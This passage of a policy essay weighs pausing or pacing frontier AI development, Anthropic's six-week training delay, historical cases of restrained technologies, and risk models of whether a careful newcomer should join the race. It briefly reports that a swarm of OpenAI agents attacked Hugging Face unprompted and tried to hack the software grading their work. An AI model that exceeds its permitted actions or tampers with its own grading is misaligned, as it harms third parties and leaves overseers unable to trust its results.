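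The benefits of the pause are just as uncertain. In a scenario where disaster is very likely, Gan estimates the chance of catastrophe at 80% if both countries race and 7% if both pause for two years. The 7% estimate holds only if whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other. If the other country carries on after the pause, the chance is 79%.

Gan still makes a convincing case that a fixed level of monitoring won't be enough if countries keep adding chips during a pause, because a cheat would need less and less time to get ahead. Countries could improve the monitoring every year, or they could stop adding chips, which in Gan's model would keep that time from shrinking further. The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. That pause would probably need both measures, because five years is much longer than any of the periods in Gan's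 examples.

### Pacing without a treaty

Amodei wants companies to begin slowing down without waiting for a treaty. The first of his essays, published in September 2026, has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators much the same access as its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Some banks already have regulators working alongside their staff.
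2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to an employees' letter of the same name, so employees as well as executives wanted what he was asking for.

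Amodei gave two reasons for the change of pace. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up AI research considerably since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents had also tried to hack the software grading their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, an equally misguided but more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

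He saw little sense in the pause that campaigners asked for in 2023 because that year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about the dangers of AI, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

This is a fair point about laboratory research, but a pause in 2023 would also have given governments time to locate chips while there were fewer of them and to begin work on monitoring. Neither job requires a capable model. If Barnett is right that advances in algorithms are almost impossible to undo, the three years since then have also made a halt harder. Scher and colleagues also object to waiting for models worth studying. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so developers who wait may wait too long. Amodei's position assumes that there is a period when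 researchers can learn about the danger from models that are not yet dangerous, and that developers will recognise it.

The second of his essays, from November, is mostly about law. According to the summary in Diario TI, Amodei wants frontier developers to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as when they release it. Government agencies or companies they license would test the models and could block their training, use or release. The law would require outside evaluators and the waiting period of 60 to 90 days before new models are used in AI research other than safety work. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares this wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the process by which AI improves AI from getting out of control.

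To pace development, he would forbid developers to train or deploy models beyond set levels of capability until safety had improved to match, whereas the MIRI treaty caps compute. A government agency would set the levels, and he proposes no figures. Capability limits are closer than compute caps to what people fear, since compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. But an inspector can know how many operations a training run will use before it starts, while often nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained. Xue Lan made this point in Hong Kong. A regulator who discovered too late that a model had passed the limit would face Barnett's problem of how to get rid of it.

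Developers have no agreed way to measure capability. OpenAI has proposed one based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common standard. Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI also published its own plan for limiting superintelligence, which relies on standards that companies would agree among themselves, with no particular role for government. Amodei thinks self-regulation is insufficient, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

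Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei gives officials great power over AI without saying how to make them trustworthy. He also thought that established companies with plenty of lawyers would write the rules to keep competitors out. Most start-ups would escape the proposed law because it would apply only to frontier developers, but his second worry is reasonable for any company that hopes to reach the frontier. His objection about officials' power applies more strongly to the treaty, because its inspectors would cover the whole world.

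Mowshowitz worries that the rules would be too weak. He expects a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that told regulators little, and he asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. He praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but says neither has given them an employee's full access, because both have trade secrets to protect. If companies won't show everything to evaluators they have invited, inspectors from a rival country should expect to see much less.

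Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The question follows from Amodei's third step, because if the United States and China could verify that both were slowing down, they would have much of what they need to verify that both had stopped. Amodei would then have less reason to call a pause infeasible, though he might still call it undesirable.

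### Six weeks at Anthropic

Companies can slow down more easily than countries. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November 2026 to the following January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei saying that the company wanted time to strengthen its security and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if progress by January was disappointing.

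BusinessToday's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company continued smaller-scale research and development during the delay. Anthropic also held back the general release of some frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. It moved dozens of people from building and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It reported fixing over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei described such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI. He also admitted that Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the one he wants the law to impose.

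The delay was small compared with the company's pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's help was a large part of the reason. At that speed, a year with six weeks of no progress would still produce about 77% more progress than a full year at the earlier speed. Anthropic kept much of the evidence for METR's estimate confidential for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't easily check it.

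Even so, the delay is evidence against the strongest claims about competition. It shows that a company can postpone its most important project without being forced to, and use the time to move people into safety work, less than two weeks after raising $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record. Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have liked hearing that the company was being careful, or the shares may have risen for other reasons, but investors clearly did not panic. Altman said in the same month that OpenAI had also slowed its internal development.

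A long global halt would differ fundamentally from Anthropic's short pause. Anthropic did not have to prove to a distrustful rival that it had stopped, and it could start again whenever it liked. It also risked little of its competitive position. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in such a close race, but a company can lose that much time and still be near the front. If it stopped for two years, it would fall far behind, and its investors and staff would probably leave for companies that had carried on. The success of a short pause is therefore weak evidence that a company could bear a long one alone.

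A global halt would avoid that problem, because nobody would be overtaking, but it would bring others that Anthropic never faced. Governments would have to find the world's chips, restrain researchers who wanted to continue, and keep this up through several changes of leadership. Six weeks is also too short for the slower dangers to appear, such as algorithms improving enough to make a limit on chips useless, a rival building a secret data centre, or people growing very tired of waiting.

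Critics of Amodei thought he had not gone far enough. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence permanently, replied that "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", as Common Dreams reported. A national law would solve the problem of competition among American companies, and neither Amodei's rules nor Casar's ban would need China's agreement to take effect. It is unclear how long the United States would keep such a law if China did not adopt a similar one.

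The two governments took a first step towards cooperation in September. Around the time of a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote to his November essay, but insisted that the United States keep its chip export controls. Those controls might give the Americans a longer lead, and so more time to respond if China broke an agreement. They also give China a reason to suspect that talk of safety is a way to hold it back, as the *Global Times* had already said of Amodei's first essay.

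A hotline lets each government warn the other that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't show how many chips the other has or what the other's companies are training. Barnett suggests that the two countries could then tell each other where their main data centres are and what their AI systems can do. Each could check these disclosures against its own intelligence and begin to learn whether the other tells the truth.

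## Technologies that were held back, and how far the comparison goes

Valuable technologies have been stopped before, and at least two research projects have collected examples. People who think that nobody can stop AI often claim that this has never happened. Sotala and Yampolskiy's narrower point, that they knew of no general-purpose technology given up for good, is hard to dispute.

### Two collections of cases

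AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop, collects cases of restraint in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them, such as risks to strangers or ethical objections. It does not qualify if they gave up the technology because it was too expensive or would have endangered them. The cases are therefore evidence about whether other people's objections can overcome self-interest. Developers of superintelligence who fear losing control of it have an additional reason to stop, because they would expect to die along with everyone else.

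AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three technologies that the group has investigated and eleven that it considers plausible candidates but has not investigated. The three are nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere) and vaccine trials in which doctors infect volunteers on purpose. The group found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then chose promising ones to study.

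According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, and might cost a thousandth of that, but climate scientists and activists have prevented nearly all experiments. Deliberately infecting volunteers in trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines through the usual process.

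It is less clear that anyone had a strong incentive to pursue these technologies. Most of the benefit of cooling the planet would go to people who hadn't paid for it, and a drug company would not necessarily have earned more by selling the same vaccine a month sooner. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases, and says the incentive might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

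Matthijs Maas, who was studying AI strategy at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, looked at a wider range of cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog. He defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it, but he also includes long delays with other causes. In an online comment, he said his list had about 160 candidates, many of which still needed proper investigation. Some states held back alone, some did so by agreement, and some had restraint imposed on them. He also rated each case on how strong the restraint was and how well it might transfer to AGI, and he called these ratings subjective.

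His examples are mixed. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and nobody built it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The list also includes AI, because the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" in the early 1990s and spent the money on more practical computing.

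All of these cases count against technological determinism, since they show technologies failing to arrive on any fixed schedule, but fewer of them count against the infeasibility premise. A sawmill that nobody built because of a misunderstanding doesn't show that people can stop a technology on purpose, and the Pentagon ended its programme for reasons other than fear of intelligent machines. Maas says that restraint seemed to come from real concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases.

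### Which cases people remember

Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens. People remember terrible new weapons and failed arms treaties, but they rarely hear about weapons that were never built. Some decisions to abandon a technology probably left no public record. When such a decision does come to light, people can easily assume that the technology would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had. Because of this selection bias, any count of known cases probably understates how often restraint happens.

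Other biases could instead make restraint look more successful than it was. Both projects searched for cases of restraint, and neither made a matching list of technologies that people feared but built anyway, so nobody can use the lists to calculate how often restraint succeeds. Some entries may not be cases of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who found petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time also stored far less energy than a tank of petrol. A ban also looks successful if a state breaks it without being detected.

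The lists are best used to find cases worth examining closely. Five of them involve either serious money or serious military power.

### Five cases

**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked biologists to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The committee feared that these might, for example, enable gut bacteria to cause cancer. Molecular biologists were eager to do the research, and people were beginning to see its value to the drug industry. The field was small, which probably made it easier to agree. Katja Grace, who has since argued for slowing AI, found in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) that everyone complied, including those who disagreed, although nobody enforced the moratorium. After seven months, in February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety guidelines. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar,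 Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during the moratorium, in November 1974, and that researchers in San Francisco later broke the guidelines in a race to clone the gene for insulin. The dangers turned out to be close to non-existent, so nobody learned whether biologists would have accepted a much longer stop.

**Human cloning and germline editing.** Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. Many countries then banned the cloning of people, and nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child, but few people want one. Editing the DNA of embryos (germline editing) is more tempting, because it could spare families from inherited diseases. Seventy countries prohibit it, according to Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*. A laboratory can do it unnoticed, and the best-known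 violation became public only in 2018, when the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed that two girls had been born from embryos he said he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists condemned him, and he received a three-year prison sentence. The ban has largely held since, but doctors also had a practical reason to wait, because the older editing technique could damage or even destroy whole chromosomes. A newer technique changes single letters of DNA, and the ban may soon face its first serious commercial opposition. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three start-ups that were considering edited pregnancies. A co-founder of one of them now runs Origin Genomics, which hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, as Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*.

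**Biological weapons.** Several armies developed these weapons in the twentieth century. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 took effect in March 1975 and now has 188 member states. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports no documented biological attack by one state on another since then. But the treaty has no verification system, partly because weapons programmes are hard to identify. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's two strongest members, had helped to draft it but secretly expanded its own programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. By the time Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992, the Soviet Union had cheated on a huge scale for most of the treaty's existence.

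**Nuclear weapons.** Governments have wanted nuclear weapons more than any other weapon. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the lesson that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Later efforts did better. Maas counts about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Sweden gave up its plans, South Korea and Taiwan gave up theirs under American pressure, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. Inspectors can find reactors and enrichment plants more easily than biological laboratories, and test explosions are very hard to hide. Even so, Israel built bombs in the 1960s, and India, Pakistan and North Korea built theirs after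 the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and the world is no closer to meeting Yudkowsky's 2001 challenge to get the whole planet to give them up.

**Nuclear power.** Electricity companies and governments wanted nuclear power, and nobody can hide a power station. Opponents stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors and had closed them all by 2023. *Efficacy of AI Activism* estimates that protests raised the probability of Germany's phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. AI Impacts reports that safety rules made plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build. A country that held back nuclear power has sometimes lost tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year, largely because people burned dirtier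 fuels instead. All this restraint was national, however, and France built dozens of reactors while its neighbours were giving them up.

### The same points for AI

| Technology | Who wanted it | How visible it was | How long restraint lasted | Whether anyone broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, then drug companies | Fairly, in a small field | Seven months | Not the moratorium, but later the guidelines |
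| Cloned or edited babies | Some parents and start-ups | Hardly, before a birth | Decades for cloning, less for editing | Yes, for editing |
| Biological weapons | Armies | Hardly | Since 1975 | Yes, the Soviet Union |
| Nuclear weapons | Governments | Fairly | Decades, in most countries | Yes, several states |
| Nuclear power | Electricity companies and governments | Very | Decades, in some countries | No, but many countries never joined |
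| AI | Companies, governments and users | Data centres very, research hardly | Weeks, at single companies | Too early to tell |

The comparison is weakest on demand. Maas lists several conditions that made it easier for states to give up a technology on their own: a long path with an uncertain reward and nothing profitable to sell on the way, a single institution in charge, and public dislike. He thinks these apply less to AI or not at all. A developer can sell each new model on the way to a more powerful one. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* adds that states controlled and funded nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies lead in AI. To stop AI, a government would have to restrain some of its richest companies rather than just cancel its own programme, as it could with bombs.

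Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* objects to using Asilomar as a precedent for pacing, because scientific rivals may be able to hold back but commercial rivals rarely do. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. The record after Asilomar is more mixed. Grace found that biotechnology companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, even though the companies were not bound by them. They had strong incentives to comply and more money for safety equipment. But they could still go on to sell insulin under the guidelines, and it is much easier for a company to obey a rule about how to make its product than a rule against making it. The record therefore supports safety standards, and perhaps Amodei's pacing, more than it supports a halt.

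Frontier data centres are as conspicuous as power stations, but AI research is even easier to hide than a biological laboratory. The purpose of a data centre can also be unclear. AI Impacts notes that one training a new model may be difficult to tell from one updating a search engine, while anyone can recognise a half-built reactor. RAND's study of four earlier technologies treats governing physical things and governing non-physical ones as different problems. Encryption, one of the non-physical technologies, is a discouraging example. The American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000, because people could copy the software anywhere. A treaty on chips could borrow from nuclear inspections, but the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted also bans research, and for that ban the Soviet biologists are the more worrying precedent.

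The greatest difference may be in how much failure the world can tolerate. He Jiankui's experiment harmed, at most, a few people. The Soviet programme killed dozens by accident but did not start a war. To someone who fears nuclear waste, two power stations are about twice as bad as one, so stopping half of them is half a success. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case restraining AI as much as nuclear power would not be enough.

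Grace worked through a similar problem for Asilomar. Suppose that dangerous organisms escape from laboratories about once a month, and that precautions halve the probability of an escape. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the precautions prevent half the harm. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, they delay the destruction by about a month. For a ban on superintelligence, the comparable figure would be the time until the first successful violation, and most of the bans discussed here had at least one within a few decades. But the projects that violated them were often cheap, small or easy to hide. As long as superintelligence needs a huge data centre, violations should be rarer and easier to catch.

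### Whether anyone gave up something they badly wanted

Those who believe AI development can't be stopped can accept all five cases and reply that people gave up things they could do without. A reader of the LessWrong post *What does it take to ban a thing* asked whether regulation had ever held back a technology that produces "piles of gold" and has no substitute with 90% of its value and few of its harms.

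Most of the five fail this test because they had substitutes. Countries without nuclear power could burn coal and gas, despite the harm. The great powers that renounced biological weapons kept their nuclear ones. Couples who risk passing on a disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one instead of editing one. But a government that expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power would see no substitute for it.

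Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for holding back a technology that has enormous military value and no substitute. Most states that considered building them still stopped, but many of those states relied on American protection or feared American punishment, and the strongest powers kept their own arsenals. This is good evidence that powerful states can hold back weaker ones, but weak evidence that they will restrain themselves. Applied to AI, it suggests that the United States and China could restrain most other countries if they agreed to do so, but it offers little evidence about whether they would agree.

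Critics of the premise reply that a technology may look worthless because people held it back. AI Impacts says that until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of building more by a constant fraction. Then opposition and regulation reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Nuclear power stayed expensive, which made it easy to say that countries had given up little. Opponents of geoengineering call it unproven and block the experiments that might prove it. If governments banned superintelligence now, people a century later might well say that it had never been possible.

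This is a good reply for nuclear power and geoengineering, but it is less convincing for cloning, which hardly anyone wanted in the first place. It also applies better to superintelligence than to today's AI, because companies already know they can sell today's models, whereas the profits from superintelligence are still a forecast. A ban that let people keep existing models would therefore cost companies possible future profits more than current income. But investors value those possible profits highly and can lobby against a ban.

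In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments routinely hold back valuable things. Their examples include drugs, housing, nuclear power and hairdressing, for which every American state requires a licence. They think much of this regulation is excessive, but say that a society able to obstruct medicine could also obstruct something deadly. Drugs are the best of these examples, because companies stand to earn billions from them and still wait years for approval. This shows that a government can restrain a rich industry within its borders. But no country fears that a rival will conquer it by licensing drugs faster, so the example does not answer the argument from China.

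Critics also object to calling a ban a failure just because it eventually ends. The shoguns' ban on firearms ended only after about 250 years, or ten generations. The infeasibility premise is usually stated as a claim about stopping AI permanently, and by that standard the shoguns' ban arguably still failed. But someone deciding what to do about AI doesn't need a permanent ban. Scher and colleagues want perhaps a few decades for safety research, and nuclear power shows that a country can hold back a profitable industry for that long.

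AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can prevent other countries from copying it. Invention takes educated people, capital, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, and countries that flout international rules seldom have all four. Once the invention exists, other countries know that it works and can borrow the designs and skills. On this view, a ban on superintelligence would have better prospects before anyone builds it than nuclear controls had after 1945. But the Soviet biological programme shows that a determined state can do secret research without any prospect of profit, and China, unlike most countries that might defy a ban, already has the educated people and the capital.

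## Why "it cannot be stopped" became a reason to build

Someone who expects every ban on AI to fail could still stay out of the field, so that expectation alone is not enough reason to build. Yudkowsky gave a further reason in 2001, fourteen years before Altman's email. He thought that if governments outlawed AI research, or if academics and the public came to regard all of it as irresponsible, the most advanced project at any given time would be much more likely to belong to a fringe group, a rogue state or some other faction that cared less about safety. He proposed selective support instead, which meant speeding up the project one wanted to succeed.

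### Who a ban leaves in the field

In insurance, adverse selection means that policies mostly attract the customers who are most likely to claim. Yudkowsky argues that a ban would have a similar effect on AI developers, removing the careful ones first and leaving the field to careless ones.

A ban could remove every careful developer and still make the world safer. Suppose half of all projects are careful and have a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe if they finish first, while the other half are careless and have a 50% risk. If each project is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is 30%. If the careful developers all obey a ban and the careless ones all ignore it, the risk rises to 50%. But if the ban has more than a 40% chance of stopping all the careless ones too, the overall risk falls below 30%.

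Adverse selection is worst when enforcement is weak. Without inspectors, only conscience and respect for the law keep people out of AI development, and careful people have more of both. If governments controlled the chips, careless developers would lose access to them along with everyone else.

Adverse selection also depends on careless groups being able to afford to take over. In September 2026 Alberto described the frontier as dominated by two American companies, and thought others would find it hard to catch up. No fringe group could replace those two soon after a ban. A Chinese company might if China had not joined the ban, and smaller groups would have a better chance as costs fell. So adverse selection is a serious objection to voluntary restraint and to a ban in one country, but not to the first few years of a ban that the United States and China both enforced.

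### Selective support

Selective support has a practical advantage over a ban. Giving money or work to a good project helps immediately, while a ban achieves nothing until its supporters have enough political power to pass it. Yudkowsky's institute launched its own AI project. It also did work that didn't involve building AI, trying to persuade other projects to take safety seriously and spreading its theory of how to make AI friendly.

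He thought a careful project could win. He estimated that making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth of the programming time needed for everything else, so skipping this work would help a project less than better funding or cleverer researchers could. He made an exception for a world with enough computing power to breed AI by trial and error. Safety work would then take up most of the programmers' time, and a project that skipped it would finish first. He wrote that humanity might survive ten leading projects in that world, but not a hundred.

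Yudkowsky also wanted the preferred project to succeed early, partly because a friendly AI could help people deal with nanotechnology and other dangers. He saw speeding up AI as a benefit of building it, while Amodei, who makes a similar case for Anthropic, considers it a drawback and admits that a leading company accelerates the whole field.

### When one more builder helps

A small model shows how large that cost can be before building does more harm than good. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates. An existing builder has a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe, and a careful newcomer has a 20% risk. The newcomer has a 25% chance of being first, and only the first AI matters. Competition from the newcomer makes both of them hurry, which adds d percentage points to each one's risk. With the newcomer in the race, the total risk in per cent is:

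0.75(30 + d) + 0.25(20 + d) = 27.5 + d

Without the newcomer the risk is 30%, so entry helps only if d is below 2.5 points. This limit is lower than the 10-point difference between 20% and 30% because even a careful newcomer will probably lose, and if it does, its effect on the winner matters more than its own precautions.

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, people in AI policy fear this kind of race most, yet people worried about AI keep founding AI companies and leading investment in them. They could be right if they are much more careful than their rivals, or if their rivals would have hurried just as much without them.

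The assumption that only the first AI matters favours the newcomer. If both developers eventually build AI and their risks of catastrophe are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 44%, even if competition doesn't increase either risk, compared with 30% if the newcomer stays out. To justify entering, the newcomer would then have to use its AI to protect people from the other developer's AI. Amodei does expect carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

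### A halt that is unlikely but possible

In the model so far, a halt has no chance of success. Suppose instead that it has a 10% chance, and that a successful halt leaves a 5% risk because somebody might break it. Without the newcomer, the total risk is 10% of 5% plus 90% of 30%, or 27.5%.

Now let the newcomer enter, with d at 1 point. If the chance of a halt is still 10%, total risk falls to about 26.2%. If entry cuts that chance to 4%, total risk rises to about 27.6%, and the newcomer has made things slightly worse. The result depends on d as follows:

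| Added risk from competition (d) | Risk if there is no halt | Chance of a halt that must remain, out of the original 10% | Original chance of a halt below which entry helps even if it destroys that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 27.5% | None | 10% |
| 1 point | 28.5% | 4.3% | 6% |
| 2 points | 29.5% | 8.2% | 2% |

In the middle row, the newcomer could reduce the chance of a halt by more than half and still do some good. But to justify entering, a would-be builder has to think both that a halt is unlikely and that entering will not reduce the chance of one by much, or that the chance is so small that losing it hardly matters.

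A new AI company could reduce that chance. Its investors and employees would lose money in a halt, and it may lobby against one. Officials may decide that the danger can't be very great if the people who warn of it are building the technology, or that the technology is already in good hands. AI Impacts observes that people use the importance of winning the race to justify giving up on coordination, because they presume that the other racers will never slow down. It also points out that the number of people building AI fast does not prove that doing so is in their interest.

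Entry might also make a halt more likely, since politicians may take a warning more seriously when it comes from a company that would lose money if they acted on it. If the newcomer raised the chance of a halt from 10% to 12%, entry would be just about worthwhile even with d at 3 points. Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei persuaded the heads of rival companies to endorse pacing, but he also tells governments that a pause is infeasible.

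Yudkowsky used a similar calculation in 2001 to illustrate how people misjudge great dangers. Instead of accepting a 20% risk, someone might choose an option with a supposed 5% chance of escaping all risk and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk. That option is far worse, with a total risk of 85.5%, but only because a failed attempt to escape raises the risk from 20% to 90%. If failure raised it only to 21%, the attempt would be very slightly better than accepting the 20%. People who agree that a campaign for a halt will probably fail can therefore disagree about whether to join it, because they disagree about how much harm a failed campaign would do.

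### Whether somebody else would have built it

Builders often say that if they stayed out, somebody else would build much the same thing at about the same time. In the model's terms, they are saying that d is close to zero.

The claim that someone else would build AI anyway is awkward for people who also hope to make it safer by building it. If someone equally good would take their place, they do no harm by building, but no good either. For both claims to hold, others would have to build AI just as fast without them, but less safely. That is possible, since many people may be able to train a large model and few may be willing to spend money on its safety.

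However, speed and influence tend to go together. Suppose that three equally capable developers each have the same small chance of succeeding in any month, and that the first success will take eight years on average. A fourth developer of the same ability has a 25% chance of being first, but it also shortens the average wait to six years. Without it, somebody else would still build the technology, but two years later on average. Under these assumptions, a newcomer always shortens the average wait by the same percentage as its chance of being first.

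Two years may be worth a lot, as Amodei now argues in his case for pacing. He could answer that two years were worth much less when Anthropic began, because models were weak. If so, a careful company does little harm by joining early. It does much more by going fast near the end, when its success has given it the means to go fastest.

Employees can use the same argument to justify staying in their jobs, since a careful engineer who resigns may be replaced by a careless one. But people who leave can also have influence. Alberto writes that concern about AI safety went mainstream in 2026 after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and posted about it.

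### Whether a careful builder changes the others

A newcomer that probably won't finish first can still do good if it makes the likely winner more careful. This was part of Anthropic's founding plan, which Amodei calls a race to the top. He says the phrase means showing that responsible practices are possible and giving other companies commercial reasons to copy them, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

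His main example is recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz likes this but cautions that candidates may name a practice to please Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts staff.

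There is also public evidence of influence. When Amodei promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic, Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Outlook India also reports Altman saying that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, so it may already have been moving that way. Still, a competitor's promise, unlike a campaigner's demand, can remove the excuse that a safety measure would put a company at a disadvantage.

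Companies copy each other's speed as well as their safety measures. In the entry model, if competition added 4 points to everyone's risk, the newcomer's entry would help only if it persuaded the existing builder to take precautions worth more than 2 points. Amodei says the race to the top works best for the leading company but works to some extent for others. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead, because a company could set an example from second place without advancing the frontier.

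### Whether a builder can spend its lead

A company that is ahead could use its lead to be careful. Yudkowsky proposed a similar idea in 2001, that an AI able to improve itself should slow down and call its programmers after a set number of unsupervised improvements, 50,000 in his example. But he added that such delays should be short compared with the gaps between projects, or a careless project would overtake the careful one. A smaller lead would therefore leave the programmers less time for checking.

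In a 2008 discussion of Yudkowsky's work, a reader calling himself Yvain wrote that, as a general rule, a careful developer should keep researching safety until the last moment when it is still confident of beating its competitors. To follow this rule, the developer must know how close its competitors are, which they have good reason to hide. It must also already be ahead, and it probably got there by moving fast, which may have led its rivals to speed up too.

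No American company is likely to be far enough ahead to slow down alone for an extra year or two of safety research and still keep its lead. That is probably one reason Amodei wants companies to slow down together, which he says would give them time without any of them losing its commercial advantage.

Anthropic might still give up what little lead it has. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. The clearest case so far is Anthropic's six-week delay in training, which is much shorter than a year.

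### Who judges the newcomer

The result of the entry model depends on the newcomer's 20%, which in practice the newcomer would estimate itself. If the true figure is 27%, entry raises the total risk to 30.25% when d is 1 point, so an underestimate of 7 points is enough to make a helpful newcomer harmful. The people who decide to enter are also likely to be those who rate their own care most highly. Several companies could each join the race believing they were the careful one, and most of them would be wrong.

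Yudkowsky came to think that he had made this kind of mistake himself. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls realizing in late 2002 that the AI he had proposed to build in 1997 would have been disastrous. Until then, he too had said that if a project delayed to work on safety, others that cared nothing for safety would get there first. He had good arguments for going ahead at full speed, but they would not have saved anyone if the AI had killed people. He had also compared himself with his rivals, when even the best project could destroy the world. He decided that he was not ready to write code and would not proceed until he knew that it was safe.

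Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, disagreed in the comments. He thought solving the safety problem would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race and have no effect on the future. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he would rather it "only probably" killed everyone than almost certainly did. He wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible because he thought it was likely to be the one that mattered.

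If the only choice is between a 95% risk and a 99% risk, Legg is right that people should prefer the 95%. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, agreed that a plan with a known 1% chance of success would be worth using if doom was otherwise 99.9% certain. But he insisted that the 1% had to be known, and that somebody who does not know what a plan will lead to has no reason to carry it out faster. They therefore disagreed partly about whether a builder could know its own chances well enough to make the comparison. Carl Shulman, a researcher who also commented, thought that cutting precautions to beat a more reckless rival was not wrong in principle. He thought the reasoning goes wrong when people apply it in a biased way, which is easy to do when it favors hurrying their own project.

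### What else follows from the premise

In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky gives up the plan to build as soon as possible without claiming that anyone could stop AI. People who believe that somebody will build AI can respond in several other ways, and some of these may do more good than becoming another builder.

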